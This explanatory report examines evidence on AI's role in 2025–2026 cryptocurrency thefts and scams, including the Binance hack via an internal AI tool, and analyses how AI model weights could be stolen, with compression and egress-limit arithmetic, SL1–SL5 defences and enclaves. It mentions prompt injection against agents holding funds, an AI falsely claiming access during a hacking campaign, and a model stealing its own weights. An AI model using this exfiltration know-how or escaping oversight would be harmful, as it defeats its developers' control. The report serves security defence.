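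A criminal would also have to get around the safeguards that testers deliberately switch off. When Wang and colleagues turned OpenAI's standard filters back on for GPT-5.5, the filters blocked every attempt to build an exploit, but the researchers did not try to trick them. A thief running a stolen or openly published model on their own computers would not face those filters, and OpenAI expects open models to soon match the abilities seen in the Hugging Face incident.

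## Has AI increased real thefts of money?

Thieves hacked more cryptocurrency services in the first half of 2026 than in any earlier half-year, but took less than half as much money as a year before. According to TRM Labs' *H1 2026 Crypto Hacks Reach Record High* (2026), thieves stole $972 million in 207 hacks, compared with $2.3 billion in 83 hacks in the first half of 2025.

Cryptocurrency is the best place to look for an effect of AI on real theft, because payments appear on public ledgers, so outsiders can add up what thieves take. Banks and other companies often keep their losses private.

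### More hacks, less money

Losses fell mostly because the total for early 2025 includes the $1.5 billion taken from Bybit. Without that theft, losses rose by about a fifth, from roughly $800 million to $972 million. But the 2026 total includes $577 million from two thefts in April, from Drift and KelpDAO. If we leave those out too, losses fell by half. One or two thefts can change a half-year's total so much that it is a poor guide to the trend.

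The number of hacks depends less on luck, and it rose steadily. TRM Labs counted 84 in the first three months of 2026, one more than in the first half of 2025, and 123 in the next three months. Code exploits accounted for 125 of these 207 hacks. Infrastructure compromises made up about 15% of the hacks but 76% of the losses, with an average loss of about $24 million, compared with $1.3 million for the other hacks. The median loss per hack was about $219,000.

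So the kind of theft that AI agents did well at on SCONE-bench is now the most common, though it accounts for a small share of the money stolen.

Other security companies also found a record number of hacks, but they disagree about how fast the number is growing. Blockaid verified 212 exploits in the first half of 2026, 3.4 times as many as in all of 2025, according to The Defiant's *Crypto Hacks Hit Record 212 Incidents in H1 2026* (2026). CertiK (2026) counted 344 incidents, one fewer than a year earlier, but its count includes phishing, which fell from 132 incidents to 63. Other incidents rose from 213 to 281.

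| Company | First half of 2026 | Losses | Earlier count | Growth in incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRM Labs | 207 | $972 million | 83 in the first half of 2025 | 2.5 times |
| Blockaid | 212 | $1.1 billion | About 62 in all of 2025 | 6.8 times the 2025 rate |
| CertiK, all incidents | 344 | $1.31 billion | 345 in the first half of 2025 | None |
| CertiK, without phishing | 281 | $949 million | 213 in the first half of 2025 | 1.3 times |

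The companies report similar totals for money stolen because they all count the few large thefts that make up most of it. Their incident counts differ because each company notices and includes a different number of small thefts. Blockaid found fewer thefts in all of 2025 than TRM Labs found in half of that year, then slightly more than TRM Labs in 2026. Part of the growth in Blockaid's count may therefore come from better detection.

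Immunefi, which runs reward programmes for people who report flaws, gives the same figures as TRM Labs, 207 incidents and $972 million, in The Block's *Crypto hack losses fall below $1 billion in H1 2026* (2026). This is probably the same count rather than independent confirmation. Immunefi's earlier report listed 94 attacks in 2024 and 97 in 2025, according to Coinlive. Comparing 207 with 97 would exaggerate the growth, because TRM Labs had already counted 83 hacks in the first half of 2025 alone. QuillAudits, which counted only decentralised finance (DeFi), the trading and lending services that run on smart contracts, found 87 hacks and $935.3 million of losses, according to The Block's *Crypto hacks hit record high in H1 2026* (2026).

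Hacks could increase without AI. TRM Labs attributes the increase to the growing number of DeFi services and tokens to attack. However, CertiK found that a growing share of code exploits hit contracts more than a year old, which suggests that attackers are going back through code they had ignored. New targets alone would not produce this pattern, but cheap AI searches would. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the number of old contracts also grows every year.

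### Drift and KelpDAO

The two big thefts of early 2026 relied on deceiving the people and systems that controlled the funds. Drift, an exchange for betting on future prices, lost $285 million on April 1. The thieves spent months posing as a trading firm and getting to know people who worked on Drift, according to Bloomberg's *AI-hacking threat pushes $130 billion crypto sector to the brink*. They then tricked employees into authorising malicious transactions. They also invented a token and faked a trading history for it, so that Drift would accept it as collateral for withdrawing real money. The withdrawals took less than 12 minutes.

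Attackers stole $292 million from KelpDAO on April 18 through a bridge, a system for moving coins between blockchains. A bridge needs a verifier to check that a transfer on one blockchain matches a real deposit on the other. The attackers compromised a single verifier, which then approved a false transfer.

The thieves used most of the stolen coins as security for loans from Aave, the largest DeFi lender, instead of selling them. Aave's depositors feared that these coins were worthless and withdrew about $9 billion in two days, and Aave needed a rescue. Most of those depositors had nothing to do with KelpDAO, so the theft clearly created an externality.

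Nick Carlsen, a former FBI analyst who now works at TRM Labs, told Bloomberg that he strongly suspects North Korean hackers used AI to plan both thefts, because they had never done anything like this before. Novelty is weak evidence, since people also invent new methods. The same month, two engineers at the venture capital firm a16z reported that in their test, AI always found the flaw in a DeFi service but could not fully design a profitable way to exploit it. They had not tested Mythos Preview, which was more capable, but Bloomberg found no evidence that the thieves had access to it. If the thieves used AI, people probably still did a good part of the planning.

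### The Binance theft

Before the end of October, North Korea appeared to have stolen less in 2026 than in 2025. Thefts linked to the country came to about $1.04 billion for the year, including one from the exchange Bitget, compared with $1.68 billion in 2025, according to *Bitget Says Suspected North Korean Hackers Stole Over $350 Million* (Computer Crime Research Center, 2026). Bitget lost more than $387 million on September 24, when attackers exploited a system that processes withdrawals and made false ones look legitimate (Grigera Naón, 2026, *North Korea accused of plundering Bitget for $387 million*).

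On October 29, 2026, thieves took about $6.36 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. TRM Labs' *North Korea Has Stolen USD 12.8 Billion in Crypto* (2026), published the next day, attributes $7.4 billion, or 85% of the value of all cryptocurrency hacks in 2026, to North Korea. That puts the worldwide total at about $8.7 billion, nearly three-quarters of it from Binance.

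Binance published a first account on November 3. Preparations for the attack began in June, when an engineer on Binance's wallet team tried to install an AI coding tool. He downloaded a tampered copy of Homebrew, a program for installing other software. A person familiar with the case told Reuters that the attackers had advertised the fake copy, so it appeared above the real one in search results (The Straits Times, *Binance hackers used fake job interview in US$6.3 billion attack*, 2026). Binance noticed the problem, replaced the computer and changed the engineer's login details, but the attackers had already learned who worked on the wallets.

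In September, they reached a second engineer, who was looking for a new job. He met online with someone posing as the chief executive of a fictitious company, then downloaded a coding assignment onto his work computer. Malicious code in the assignment gave the attackers control of the computer, and Binance's security software did not detect it, according to Fakti (2026).

On October 20, the attackers used that computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take over the computers of two wallet engineers. One of these engineers had permission to install programs on Binance's servers (The Block, *Binance says hackers used fake job interview, internal AI tool*, 2026). Nine days later, the attackers used this permission and stolen login details to run a program that could reach the service that signs Binance's transactions.

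Binance's own systems signed the withdrawals, so the attackers did not need to copy any private keys. The money came from hot wallets, which stay connected to the internet so that customers can withdraw quickly. In four minutes, the attackers took 233 million coins of the cryptocurrency XRP from five of these wallets. They also took about 18,270 bitcoins.

The attackers took most of the money in about 20 minutes, but the last theft came nearly four hours after the first, when Binance had already suspended withdrawals. The attackers had used a feature of the Ethereum blockchain to keep their permission to move funds, and Binance had to devise new procedures to cancel it.

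Binance says that it and others froze or intercepted about $2.85 billion, or 45% of the total. TRM Labs puts the figure at nearly $2.7 billion and says that the thieves still held $2.4 billion in coins that no issuer can freeze. Binance paid for the loss itself. The loss was about 4.4% of the exchange's holdings, according to The Block's *Binance* (2026), so a theft four times the size of the previous record did not threaten its survival.

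On October 31, the FBI blamed the Binance hack on TraderTraitor, the North Korean group it also holds responsible for the Bybit theft. The FBI said it had watched members of the group convert the stolen coins into ether, Ethereum's currency, according to Financial Express' *'Political provocation': North Korea hits back at FBI's $6B Binance hack allegations*. North Korea denies any involvement. Kim Yo-jong, the sister of its leader, suggested that the United States stood to gain from any coins it recovered, according to The Korea Times' *N. Korean leader's sister blasts FBI's crypto theft probe as 'political provocation'* (2026). President Trump told reporters, "We don't know if it's North Korea", according to Arab News' *N. Korea slams FBI allegations over Binance hack as ‘grave’ provocation*.

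The thieves used AI as bait in June and to move between computers in October, but neither shows that they had AI of their own. Shortly after the theft, before Binance disclosed the role of its internal AI tool, Goncalo Magalhaes, head of security at Immunefi, told The National that there was no sign of AI use. Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, considers the abuse of that tool the new part of the attack. Segal says the other steps did not need a language model, according to UA.News' *Expert says Binance’s internal AI was used in hack*.

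The fake job test predates today's AI agents. SecurityWeek's *FBI Blames North Korea for $308M Cryptocurrency Hack* (2024) reports that the FBI blamed the same group for stealing $308 million from the Japanese exchange DMM in 2024, in an attack that involved tricking someone into downloading a malicious program disguised as a pre-employment test. TraderTraitor could have used AI to write messages to the Binance engineers or to disguise a face on the video call, and neither would leave a trace on a blockchain, but every known step could have been carried out without AI.

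The theft shows that a company's own AI can make it easier to rob, even if the thieves use no AI. If an internal AI tool has access to many employees' computers, an attacker who takes over one of those computers can reach the others through the tool. Some companies also let AI agents control money directly. Blockaid describes a $216,000 theft from one such service, Bankr, as the first of its kind. The firm expects more such thefts, mainly through prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the AI will read.

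### Scams

Scams take more money than hacks in most years, but the FBI's total for internet-crime losses doesn't show how much AI contributed to those losses.

Cryptocurrency scams took at least $14 billion worldwide in 2025, according to the analysis company Chainalysis. PYMNTS's *Chainalysis Says AI Scams Drove Crypto Fraud up 17% in 2025* (2026) compares this with $12 billion in 2024. That comparison probably understates the growth, because Chainalysis has already raised its 2024 total from an initial $9.9 billion and thinks the 2025 total could pass $17 billion. The growth is about 40% whether we compare the two initial estimates or the two higher figures.

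Chainalysis also compared scams with and without links to AI. According to Investment Executive, it looked for known scammers who had paid in cryptocurrency for AI tools, such as software for making deepfakes (realistic fake video or audio) and swapping faces on video. Operations that had made such payments took $3.2 million on average, compared with $719,000 for the rest. They also received more transfers a day (35.1 versus 3.89) and earned more a day ($4,838 versus $518), according to ForkLog.

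Daily income and the number of transfers are both about nine times as high for the AI-linked scams. AI-linked scammers therefore seem to collect more payments rather than larger ones, as expected if AI replaces labour. The Next Web's *Crypto impersonation scams grew 1,400% as AI supercharged fraud* points out that a romance scam used to need a trained person to talk to the victim in their own language for weeks. The number of such people limited how many victims a gang could work on at once, but AI can now do much of the talking.

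But the comparison doesn't show that AI caused the higher income. A scammer who already makes a lot of money can afford more tools and has more victims to use them on. If gangs bought face-swapping software only after making their first million dollars, the AI-linked group would earn far more on average even if AI added nothing. The comparison also has an error that would make the benefit of AI look smaller than it is, because scammers who used a free chatbot, or paid for an ordinary one by bank card, would be in the group without links to AI.

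The published averages compare different gangs. A better test would follow the same gangs before and after they bought AI tools and compare them with similar gangs that bought none.

The industry-wide figures also don't fit the simple explanation that AI lets scammers reach more people. Chainalysis found that the average loss rose from $782 in 2024 to $2,764 in 2025. If this means the average payment, and the total grew by 40%, then scammers received about 60% fewer payments than the year before. Similarly, CertiK's data show that phishing incidents fell by half between the first halves of 2025 and 2026, but losses fell by only 11%, and four attacks on rich targets accounted for about 85% of the money. Thieves may still have used AI in these attacks, for example to research their victims.

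Impersonation scams grew fastest. Their volume rose by 1,400% in 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Impersonation Fraud Drives Record $17bn in Crypto Losses*. Much of this impersonation needs no fake video. In one large campaign, scammers sent text messages posing as E-ZPass, the American road-toll system. New York prosecutors also accused a 23-year-old of taking nearly $16 million by posing as customer support for the crypto exchange Coinbase.

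Fake video may help thieves most by getting them past identity checks. The Indian government has warned of callers who persuade people to blink, turn their heads or speak on camera, then use the recordings to make deepfakes that pass a bank's checks, according to The Pioneer's *Centre warns of AI-driven cyber fraud threats targeting financial systems, issues advisory*. If this works often, thieves could open accounts in other people's names and would depend less on money mules.

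AI disguises also help thieves get hired. Fortune (2025) reported that North Koreans working remotely for cryptocurrency companies used AI to pretend they lived in other countries, such as the United States, and then used their access to cause large breaches. Thieves who get hired this way don't have to bribe or trick an insider.

### Break-ins at banks and other companies

Outside cryptocurrency, there are well-documented cases in which AI carried out much of the attack, but few reliable figures for the money lost. In the ransomware attack Axios reported, which investigators call JadePuffer, one hacker used AI agents to write exploits, steal data and negotiate with the victim. When an exploit needed changing, the AI rewrote it in 31 seconds.

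It's less clear that JadePuffer was a good way to make money. Aaron Walton of the security company Expel noted that the AI may have invented the bitcoin address for the ransom. It also left no way to restore the victim's files. A ransom paid to an invented address would not reach the thief, and a victim who learned that the files were gone for good would have less reason to pay.

In another attack, a lone hacker used AI to break into a company's cloud systems in 72 hours. The security company Sygnia estimates that this would normally have taken weeks. If the thief's labour is the main expense, saving that much time would make an attack several times cheaper. The hacker used well-known methods, so AI sped up the attack but did not make a new kind of attack possible.

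Recorded Future's *H1 2026 Malware and Vulnerability Trends* (2026) found that most attackers who used AI added it to methods they already had. They used it for single tasks, such as writing part of a program or working out what was on a phone's screen, and rarely to run a whole attack. Attackers exploited 215 software flaws, up 34% from 161 a year earlier. They exploited 38% of these flaws before the official disclosure or within a week of it, too soon for a company that takes two weeks to install a patch. But 17 of the flaws dated from 2020 or earlier, and attackers have little need for AI to exploit flaws that have been public for so long.

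In a more direct case of AI-assisted theft, India's computer emergency agency, CERT-In, has warned of an attacker it calls CRAFTY FALCON, which targets banks, other lenders, payment companies and cryptocurrency exchanges. CryptoPotato's *Crypto Firms Under Attack* reports that the attacker steals wallet keys and uses the victims' own payment systems to send money out. It often gets in through test versions of a company's software left open to the internet. Sometimes it first sends one rupee (about one US cent) to check that a false payment will go through.

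Investigators identified several publicly available AI hacking tools that the attacker used, including PentAGI, in which AI agents work together to break into a system. These tools can carry out a series of steps on their own and adapt when the target responds. Identifying the tools is stronger evidence of AI use than guessing from how clever the attack was. Some of the targeted firms confirmed that attacks had succeeded, but CERT-In has given no total for the losses. The CRAFTY FALCON case therefore shows that thieves use AI agents against financial firms, but not how much more they steal as a result.

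CRAFTY FALCON also attacks at weekends and on holidays, when fewer people are watching, and returns to firms that haven't finished fixing their systems after a warning from CERT-In. This further supports Manheim's view that apathy can persist after a clear warning.

### How investigators decide that a thief used AI

Most claims that AI was behind a particular theft are inferences. More than half a dozen security researchers told Bloomberg that, to judge whether AI was involved, they look at how sophisticated the attack was, which methods the thieves used and how hard the target was to find. They also treated the sudden rise in thefts as a sign of AI, which is circular if the question is whether AI caused the rise. Many of these researchers work for companies that sell protection, so they have a commercial reason to take the threat seriously, though they may still be right.

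Large losses also came before capable AI. DeFi losses peaked at $2.62 billion in 2022, when no AI system could have carried out such thefts by itself. They fell to $534 million by 2024, then rose to $680 million in 2025, about a quarter of the peak. The Bybit theft happened in February 2025, before most of the models that did well in the tests of smart contract theft were released, so a skilled team with months to prepare could evidently steal more than a billion dollars without them.

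The evidence that AI has increased thefts is stronger for small code exploits. Immunefi's yearly counts barely changed in 2024 and 2025, and TRM Labs' count jumped in 2026, soon after Xiao and colleagues found that AI agents could exploit about half of the contracts in their test. Most of the increase is in the type of theft that agents do best, and attackers are returning to old code that people had little reason to reread. None of these facts is strong evidence alone, but together they make it likely that AI caused part of the increase in the number of hacks.

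CertiK attributes $152 million of losses to code exploits in the first half of 2026. Even if every one of those thefts had depended on AI, they would make up only 12% of the losses CertiK counted in that period. AI could have a much larger effect through scams, but the evidence on scams doesn't separate the effect of AI tools from that of the gangs that buy them.

Better evidence would have to come from people who can see the AI being used. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that attackers had used its Claude model to try to break into about 30 organisations, including financial institutions, and had succeeded in a few cases. Investigators sometimes find malicious software that still contains the prompts, or instructions, a hacker gave to an AI model. Walton told Axios that hackers are still more likely to use Claude and ChatGPT than open models, which take more expertise and computing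 power to run. As long as that is true, Anthropic and OpenAI can detect some thefts that blockchain investigators would miss. No AI company would have a record of a thief using an open model on a private computer.

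## How could model weights be stolen, and which steps does AI make easier?

Unlike cryptocurrency thefts, thefts of model weights leave no public record. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, nobody had publicly confirmed a theft of weights by December 2025, so most evidence on how one could happen comes from security experts' judgement.

RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* provides the common framework. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts, including government specialists and security staff at leading AI companies. They listed nine categories of attack vectors, 38 in all, which are methods that bring a thief closer to the weights. Attackers had already used the vast majority of these methods against other kinds of real systems.

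### Attackers and security levels

RAND sorts attackers into five classes by the people, time, money and existing access they can put into one operation. Each security level is meant to stop one class. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use the same classes in RAND's 2026 report on research know-how.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Resources for one operation | Examples of what the level adds |
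|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person with limited skill, several days, up to $1,000 | Two-factor authentication, regular updates, access logs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Weights kept only on servers, hardware security keys, outside reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal gangs and insiders | Ten experienced people, several months, up to $1 million | Software that lets staff use the weights without copying them, two independent layers of security |
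| SL4 | Standard operations by leading cyber powers | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million | Hardware limits on outgoing data, encryption during use, four layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion | A completely isolated network, eight layers |

RAND groups insiders with gangs because defending against them costs about the same, though an insider may have far less money and skill. Its experts largely agreed on what SL1 and SL2 require but disagreed much more about the top levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation.

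The classes assume that a bigger operation needs more people, and AI weakens that assumption. An article in the online journal Just Security discusses AI systems that could run a whole hacking campaign alone. It includes only systems that could handle a campaign that now takes tens of experienced hackers several months and costs at least $1 million, which is slightly above the class that SL3 should stop. If one person could rent such a system, a company with SL2 protection would no longer be safe from lone hackers.

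States also have resources that AI can't supply, such as legal cover, access to communications networks and footholds built up over decades. RAND found eight attack methods that were probably feasible only for its two classes of state attacker. AI is therefore likely to narrow the gap in ability between lone hackers and gangs more than the gap between gangs and states.

### Which methods AI makes easier

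RAND did not rate how much AI helps with each category of attack. The last column below is an inference from later tests and thefts.

| Category (number of methods) | Example | Likely help from AI |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code (4) | Exploiting a zero-day | Much |
| Compromising existing credentials (4) | Tricking an employee into giving up a password | Much |
| Undermining the access control system (4) | Exploiting a mistake in login software | Much, where the weakness is in code |
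| Bypassing the main security system (3) | Finding a less secure copy of the weights | Much |
| AI-specific attacks (5) | Training another model on the target's answers | Some |
| Supply chain attacks (3) | Hiding malicious code in software the company uses | Much for software, little for hardware |
| Human intelligence (5) | Bribing an employee | Little for bribery, more for fake job applicants |
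| Nontrivial access to data or networks (3) | Tapping a cable | Little |
| Unauthorised physical access (7) | Breaking into a data centre | Little |

AI probably helps most with finding software flaws. RAND reported in 2024 that a single zero-day sold for $10,000 to $2.5 million. Monitoring software and a few layers of defence may stop a thief with two zero-days, but a thief with 50 can defeat the layers one after another. RAND expected only capable states to have that many. China, for example, requires people who find a flaw to tell the state before they tell the software's maker.

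AI could give other attackers a similar supply of unknown flaws. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, by the AI policy think tank IAPS, cites Anthropic's finding that Mythos Preview improved most at discovering such flaws. Attackers may not need much skill to use these tools. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) found that the AI available in April 2026 made hacking abilities much more widely available than the language models of 2025 had. In an earlier RAND study, however, people with AI tools still struggled, and the benefit was not statistically significant.

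*Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), an August paper on export controls for AI, argues that AI helps attackers exploit existing gaps on a larger scale but does not yet get them into organisations with sound basic security. That fits Anthropic's accidental break-ins, where weak passwords were enough. It fits less well with the Hugging Face incident, in which agents used zero-days, or with GPT-6 Astra's browser attack, because even a careful company can't install a patch for a flaw that nobody has reported.

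Stealing logins was cheap even before AI agents. RAND cites a phishing service that could get past two-factor authentication for $400 a month. It also describes Lapsus$, a loose group that included teenagers and reached sensitive information at Microsoft, Nvidia and Samsung partly by deceiving people. AI makes it easier to write a convincing message for each employee, and RAND expected this to be one of the first hacking tasks that AI would improve. Hardware security keys, which RAND includes at SL2, still resist even convincing phishing messages because the employee has no code to type into a fake site.

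Agents are also well suited to searching for passwords left in public code, badly configured servers and forgotten copies of files. Experts consulted by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues thought even amateurs could exploit exposed passwords and configuration mistakes, because these attacks depend mainly on the defender's errors. AI helps here more by searching faster and for longer than by adding skill. The same experts rated attacks through shared software as feasible for every class of attacker, whereas tampering with hardware usually requires physical access or a relationship with a manufacturer.

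AI companies are also vulnerable to distillation, which trains a new model on an existing model's answers. This copies some of the model's ability without taking its weights, but the copy usually performs much worse than the original. A company's own AI assistants can also make it vulnerable if they have too much access, as at Binance.

AI helps much less with steps that someone has to do in person. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of a device, but somebody still has to plug it in. AI might help a spy choose which employee to bribe, but the spy still has to find the money and persuade the employee to risk prison. AI can do more of the work in other methods that target people, such as submitting fake job applications and searching stolen emails for blackmail material.

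Mistakes also matter more in a theft of weights than in mass theft. An attacker with one well-guarded target has far fewer chances than a thief with thousands of small ones, and a clumsy attempt may alert the company's security team. Irregular's *From AI-assisted to AI-orchestrated* describes a state hacking campaign in which the AI often claimed access it did not have, so people had to check whether the stolen logins worked.

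Most thefts of weights would combine several methods, and strong defenses against one category of attack don't make up for weak defenses against another. A company with excellent software security can still lose its weights through a badly protected spare copy. AI therefore only has to help with every step of one workable route to make theft easier, not with all nine categories. Defenders can respond by ensuring every route includes a step that AI does little to shorten, such as entering a guarded building or waiting for a very large file to transfer.

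### Why size protects weights

A thief can send a cryptocurrency private key out of a network in an instant because it is typically 32 bytes, but a leading model takes up terabytes. If a thief can send out one megabyte (a million bytes) per second without anyone noticing, one terabyte (a million megabytes) takes about 11.6 days. Compressing the file 16-fold cuts this to about 17 hours.

The shorter transfer also gives defenders less time to notice. Suppose they have a 5% chance of discovering the theft on each day it continues. The thief then has a 55% chance of finishing an 11.6-day transfer undetected, but a 96% chance of finishing a 17-hour one.

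Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, tested how much model weights can be compressed. Companies already compress models to run them more cheaply, but the compressed version has to work quickly every time someone uses it. A thief doesn't need the stolen file to work right away, so compression can leave it too damaged to use as long as the thief can repair it later.

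The researchers divided each layer's weights into small groups and replaced each group with the closest match from a short list of patterns. They stored the list and, for each group, a reference to its pattern, then compressed the remaining errors in the same way. After rebuilding the model, they trained it further to recover lost performance.

They tried this on two small open models from the Chinese company Alibaba. The original models use 16 bits per weight. The scores below are percentages on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge where guessing scores about 25%.

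| Model | Bits per weight | Reduction in size | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 16 (original) | None | 56.5 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 2.03 | 8-fold | 55.5 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 1.15 | 14-fold | 54.9 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.58 | 28-fold | 48.4 |
| Qwen2-7B | 16 (original) | None | 70.5 |
| Qwen2-7B | 3.01 | 5-fold | 65.5 |
| Qwen2-7B | 2.26 | 7-fold | 61.2 |
| Qwen2-7B | 1.52 | 11-fold | 48.5 |

The main result is that the smaller model lost 1.6 points when compressed to 1.15 bits. Brown and colleagues call this 16-fold compression, but going from 16 bits to 1.15 is closer to 14-fold, so the terabyte in the example would take 20 hours instead of 17. At the same size, a model compressed with a leading method designed for running models efficiently scored no better than guessing. The repair used a billion tokens, about 0.01% of the original training text. Random weights given the same extra training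 scored only 25.6%, so the compressed file must have kept most of the model's knowledge.

The 1.6-point drop on MMLU probably understates the damage. At 1.15 bits, the smaller model was also worse at predicting ordinary web text, giving the correct next token about a third less probability on average than the original did. A thief who wanted a model for long hacking or research tasks might lose more capability than the MMLU drop suggests.

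The larger model lost 22 points at 11-fold compression, but the researchers repaired it with only 50 million tokens, a twentieth as many as they used for the smaller model, so it's unclear whether larger models are harder to compress or this one just needed more repair. Brown and colleagues suspect that larger models are easier to compress, because the weights of Meta's Llama-3-70B changed surprisingly little even at 160-fold compression. They did not fully test what that compressed model could do, so this is weak evidence for the paper's claim that a thief could compress weights up to 100-fold with little drawback.

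The saving is also smaller if the company has already compressed its model. If the one-terabyte file uses 8 bits per weight, reducing that to 1.15 bits makes the file only about seven times smaller, and the transfer takes about 40 hours.

Brown and colleagues also estimated how long it would take to steal a model of roughly GPT-4's size, 3.6 terabytes, from a public service running it. They assumed that the thief already controlled the server and had to send data slowly to avoid notice, with a 0.1% chance of discovery each day. In some of their scenarios, compression cut the transfer from months to days. But they left out the computing needed to compress the weights on the victim's machines, which defenders might notice. They also assumed that the daily chance of discovery stays the same however active the thief is. The results are evidence that file size offers less protection than it seems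 to, but they are less useful for forecasting how long a real theft would take.

### Limits on outgoing data

The most direct way to use the weights' large size against a thief is to limit how fast data can leave the machines that hold them. A limit built into hardware works even when the thief controls the software and nobody has noticed. RAND's experts disagreed about this measure more than about most others. Some thought it extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought it ineffective and very disruptive.

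Both views can be right, depending on what the model is for. For one terabyte of weights to take a year to steal, a company would have to limit outgoing data to about 32 kilobytes per second. If the thief could compress the weights 16-fold, the limit would drop to 2 kilobytes per second, or about 330 English words. That could be enough for a research group that mostly needs short results, but not for a popular chatbot.

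Brown and colleagues assume 100 million daily users who each receive ten pages of text. That comes to about three terabytes a day, nearly the size of the model. Adding an image and half an hour of audio per user would multiply the data by about a thousand. A company can't keep such a service's total output far below the size of its model without cutting off customers.

A company can still limit how much data each server sends. If 10,000 servers shared the text equally, each would send about 300 megabytes a day. At that rate, stealing the full model through one server would take 33 years, or two years after 16-fold compression. This protection weakens if the thief controls many servers, so the company would also need to watch for unusual activity across all of them.

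The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is an early draft written for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that works with AI companies and security specialists. It requires a hardware limit on outgoing data, but says the limit works only if the model is much larger than the outputs the company has to send out. Otherwise, the company needs other controls. The draft does not yet give a figure for the limit, because the right one depends on the model's size and how long a thief might keep trying.

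Companies can keep the limit useful by sending out less data. Thiergart and colleagues suggest removing the model's written reasoning from its answers and combining experimental results before sending them out. They also suggest that any system that needs a lot of the model's output should run inside the protected area.

### Isolated enclaves

Thiergart and colleagues designed the SL5 standard mainly for a company whose AI model is close to doing AI research by itself. The model could be worth more for internal research than for sale to customers, so the company might be willing to keep it off the internet.

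The standard puts research on a network with no outside connections. The network contains "weight enclaves", smaller areas that hold only the weights and the systems that must use them directly. Staff can't run a program in an enclave until it has been tested and cryptographically signed, and the AI chips won't run unsigned code. Experiments designed by the AI run on confined machines outside the enclave, where they can't read the weights.

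Each enclave has to fit in one building. To move out more data than the limit allows, someone has to carry it on an encrypted drive. This could make it impractical to train one model across several data centres, and Thiergart and colleagues list the problem as unresolved.

The building has no wireless devices, and no windows unless safety rules require them. It is shielded against leaking radio signals that could reveal what the computers are doing. People enter through double doors designed to stop anyone from following them in. Two people with the highest level of vetting must be present at all times.

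Using AI to find a flaw in the company's website would help a thief little, because under this design the website has no connection to the weights. The thief would need an insider, a compromised supplier or access to the building. AI makes supplier attacks easier, and according to the standard, nobody can yet reliably detect training data that an attacker has tampered with. Still, the design forces a thief to rely more on the methods that AI helps with least.

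The draft has no specific measures against a model that tries to steal its own weights, although Thiergart and colleagues think that many defences against states would also work against it. An AI running inside the enclave is already past most of the barriers that a human thief would have to cross, so the limit on outgoing data would be especially important.

### Encryption during use

Encrypting stored weights protects them if someone steals a disk, but a chip has to decrypt them to run the model. Confidential computing uses hardware to keep other programs and even the computer's operator out of the area where this happens. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that it was the right next step, although it was not ready for full commercial use in 2024. In the later *AI Security Priorities*, experts ranked it fourth in importance among all the measures they considered, and ranked a tamper-proof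 hardware module for weights eighth.

Today's confidential computing leaves the weights unencrypted in the AI chip's memory, according to *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026). The hardware controls which programs can read them, but someone who could attach equipment to the chip might get around this. Confidential computing also slows responses by about 10–20%, and Jain and colleagues say most companies run their models without it.

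Software can scramble where the weights sit in memory, so that a thief who copied the memory from outside would struggle to put the model back together. This doesn't help if the thief controls the software that runs the model. The SL5 standard calls for stronger protection in the chips themselves, including encrypted links between chips and resistance to physical tampering. Chip makers have to add these features before manufacturing, so an AI company that waits until it needs them will be too late.

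### Fewer people with access

A thief could bribe, blackmail or impersonate anyone who can copy the weights. Some of RAND's experts thought weights could not be secure unless at most a few tens of people had access, while others thought cutting access that far was unnecessary or impractical.

Most researchers need to run or adjust a model but don't need a copy of its weights, so RAND suggests giving them software that lets them do this without copying the file. A thief with a stolen password could then use the model for a while but not copy it. The SL5 standard also requires two people to approve sensitive operations on the weights, so a thief would have to corrupt or deceive both. It sets five levels of staff vetting too, but expresses doubt that private background checks are good enough against the most capable states.

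If other defenses fail, a hidden mark in the weights could help the owner trace a stolen copy. Brown and colleagues tested a mark that records when and where a copy was made, and adding it took a tenth of a second for one layer of a model. The mark survived a small amount of further training, but they did not test whether a thief could deliberately remove it. Training a model to resist compression worked less well, making it only 3–10% harder to compress.

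### Secrets small enough to say aloud

Limits on outgoing data don't protect the methods used to build a model, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call algorithmic insights. These include model designs, training techniques and ways to run a model more efficiently. Some fill tens of thousands of lines of code, but others fit in a few sentences. A one-page description of a new training method could pass through the 2-kilobyte limit in about two seconds, or an employee could explain it in conversation.

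These secrets can be very valuable, since better methods halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of language-model performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. A thief who steals weights gets one finished model, whereas a stolen training method could improve every model the thief builds afterwards. But the thief needs enough chips, data and skilled engineers to use the method. A criminal gang would probably have to sell it, while a rival AI company or a state with its own AI programme could use it directly.

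Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted 20 experts to extend RAND's framework to these secrets, and identified 44 attack methods, six of them new. The new ones include drawing information out of people in conversation, learning it from former employees and reading it over someone's shoulder. The experts worried most about methods that work through people, including accidental leaks in conference talks and casual chats.

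AI may therefore help more with stealing research secrets than with stealing weights. A thief who poses as a recruiter and gets an engineer's password still has to reach the weights and get a huge file out, but one who persuades a researcher to explain a new training method in an interview already has the secret. AI can hold many such conversations at once and ask informed follow-up questions.

The main defence is compartmentalisation, which means giving each person only the secrets they need. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe five levels. At level two, staff informally limit sensitive work to the relevant teams. Level three adds formal groups with their own access lists, and level four uses encryption to separate the groups' files. At level five, nobody may belong to more than one of the most sensitive groups, and staff can't work on the secrets from home.

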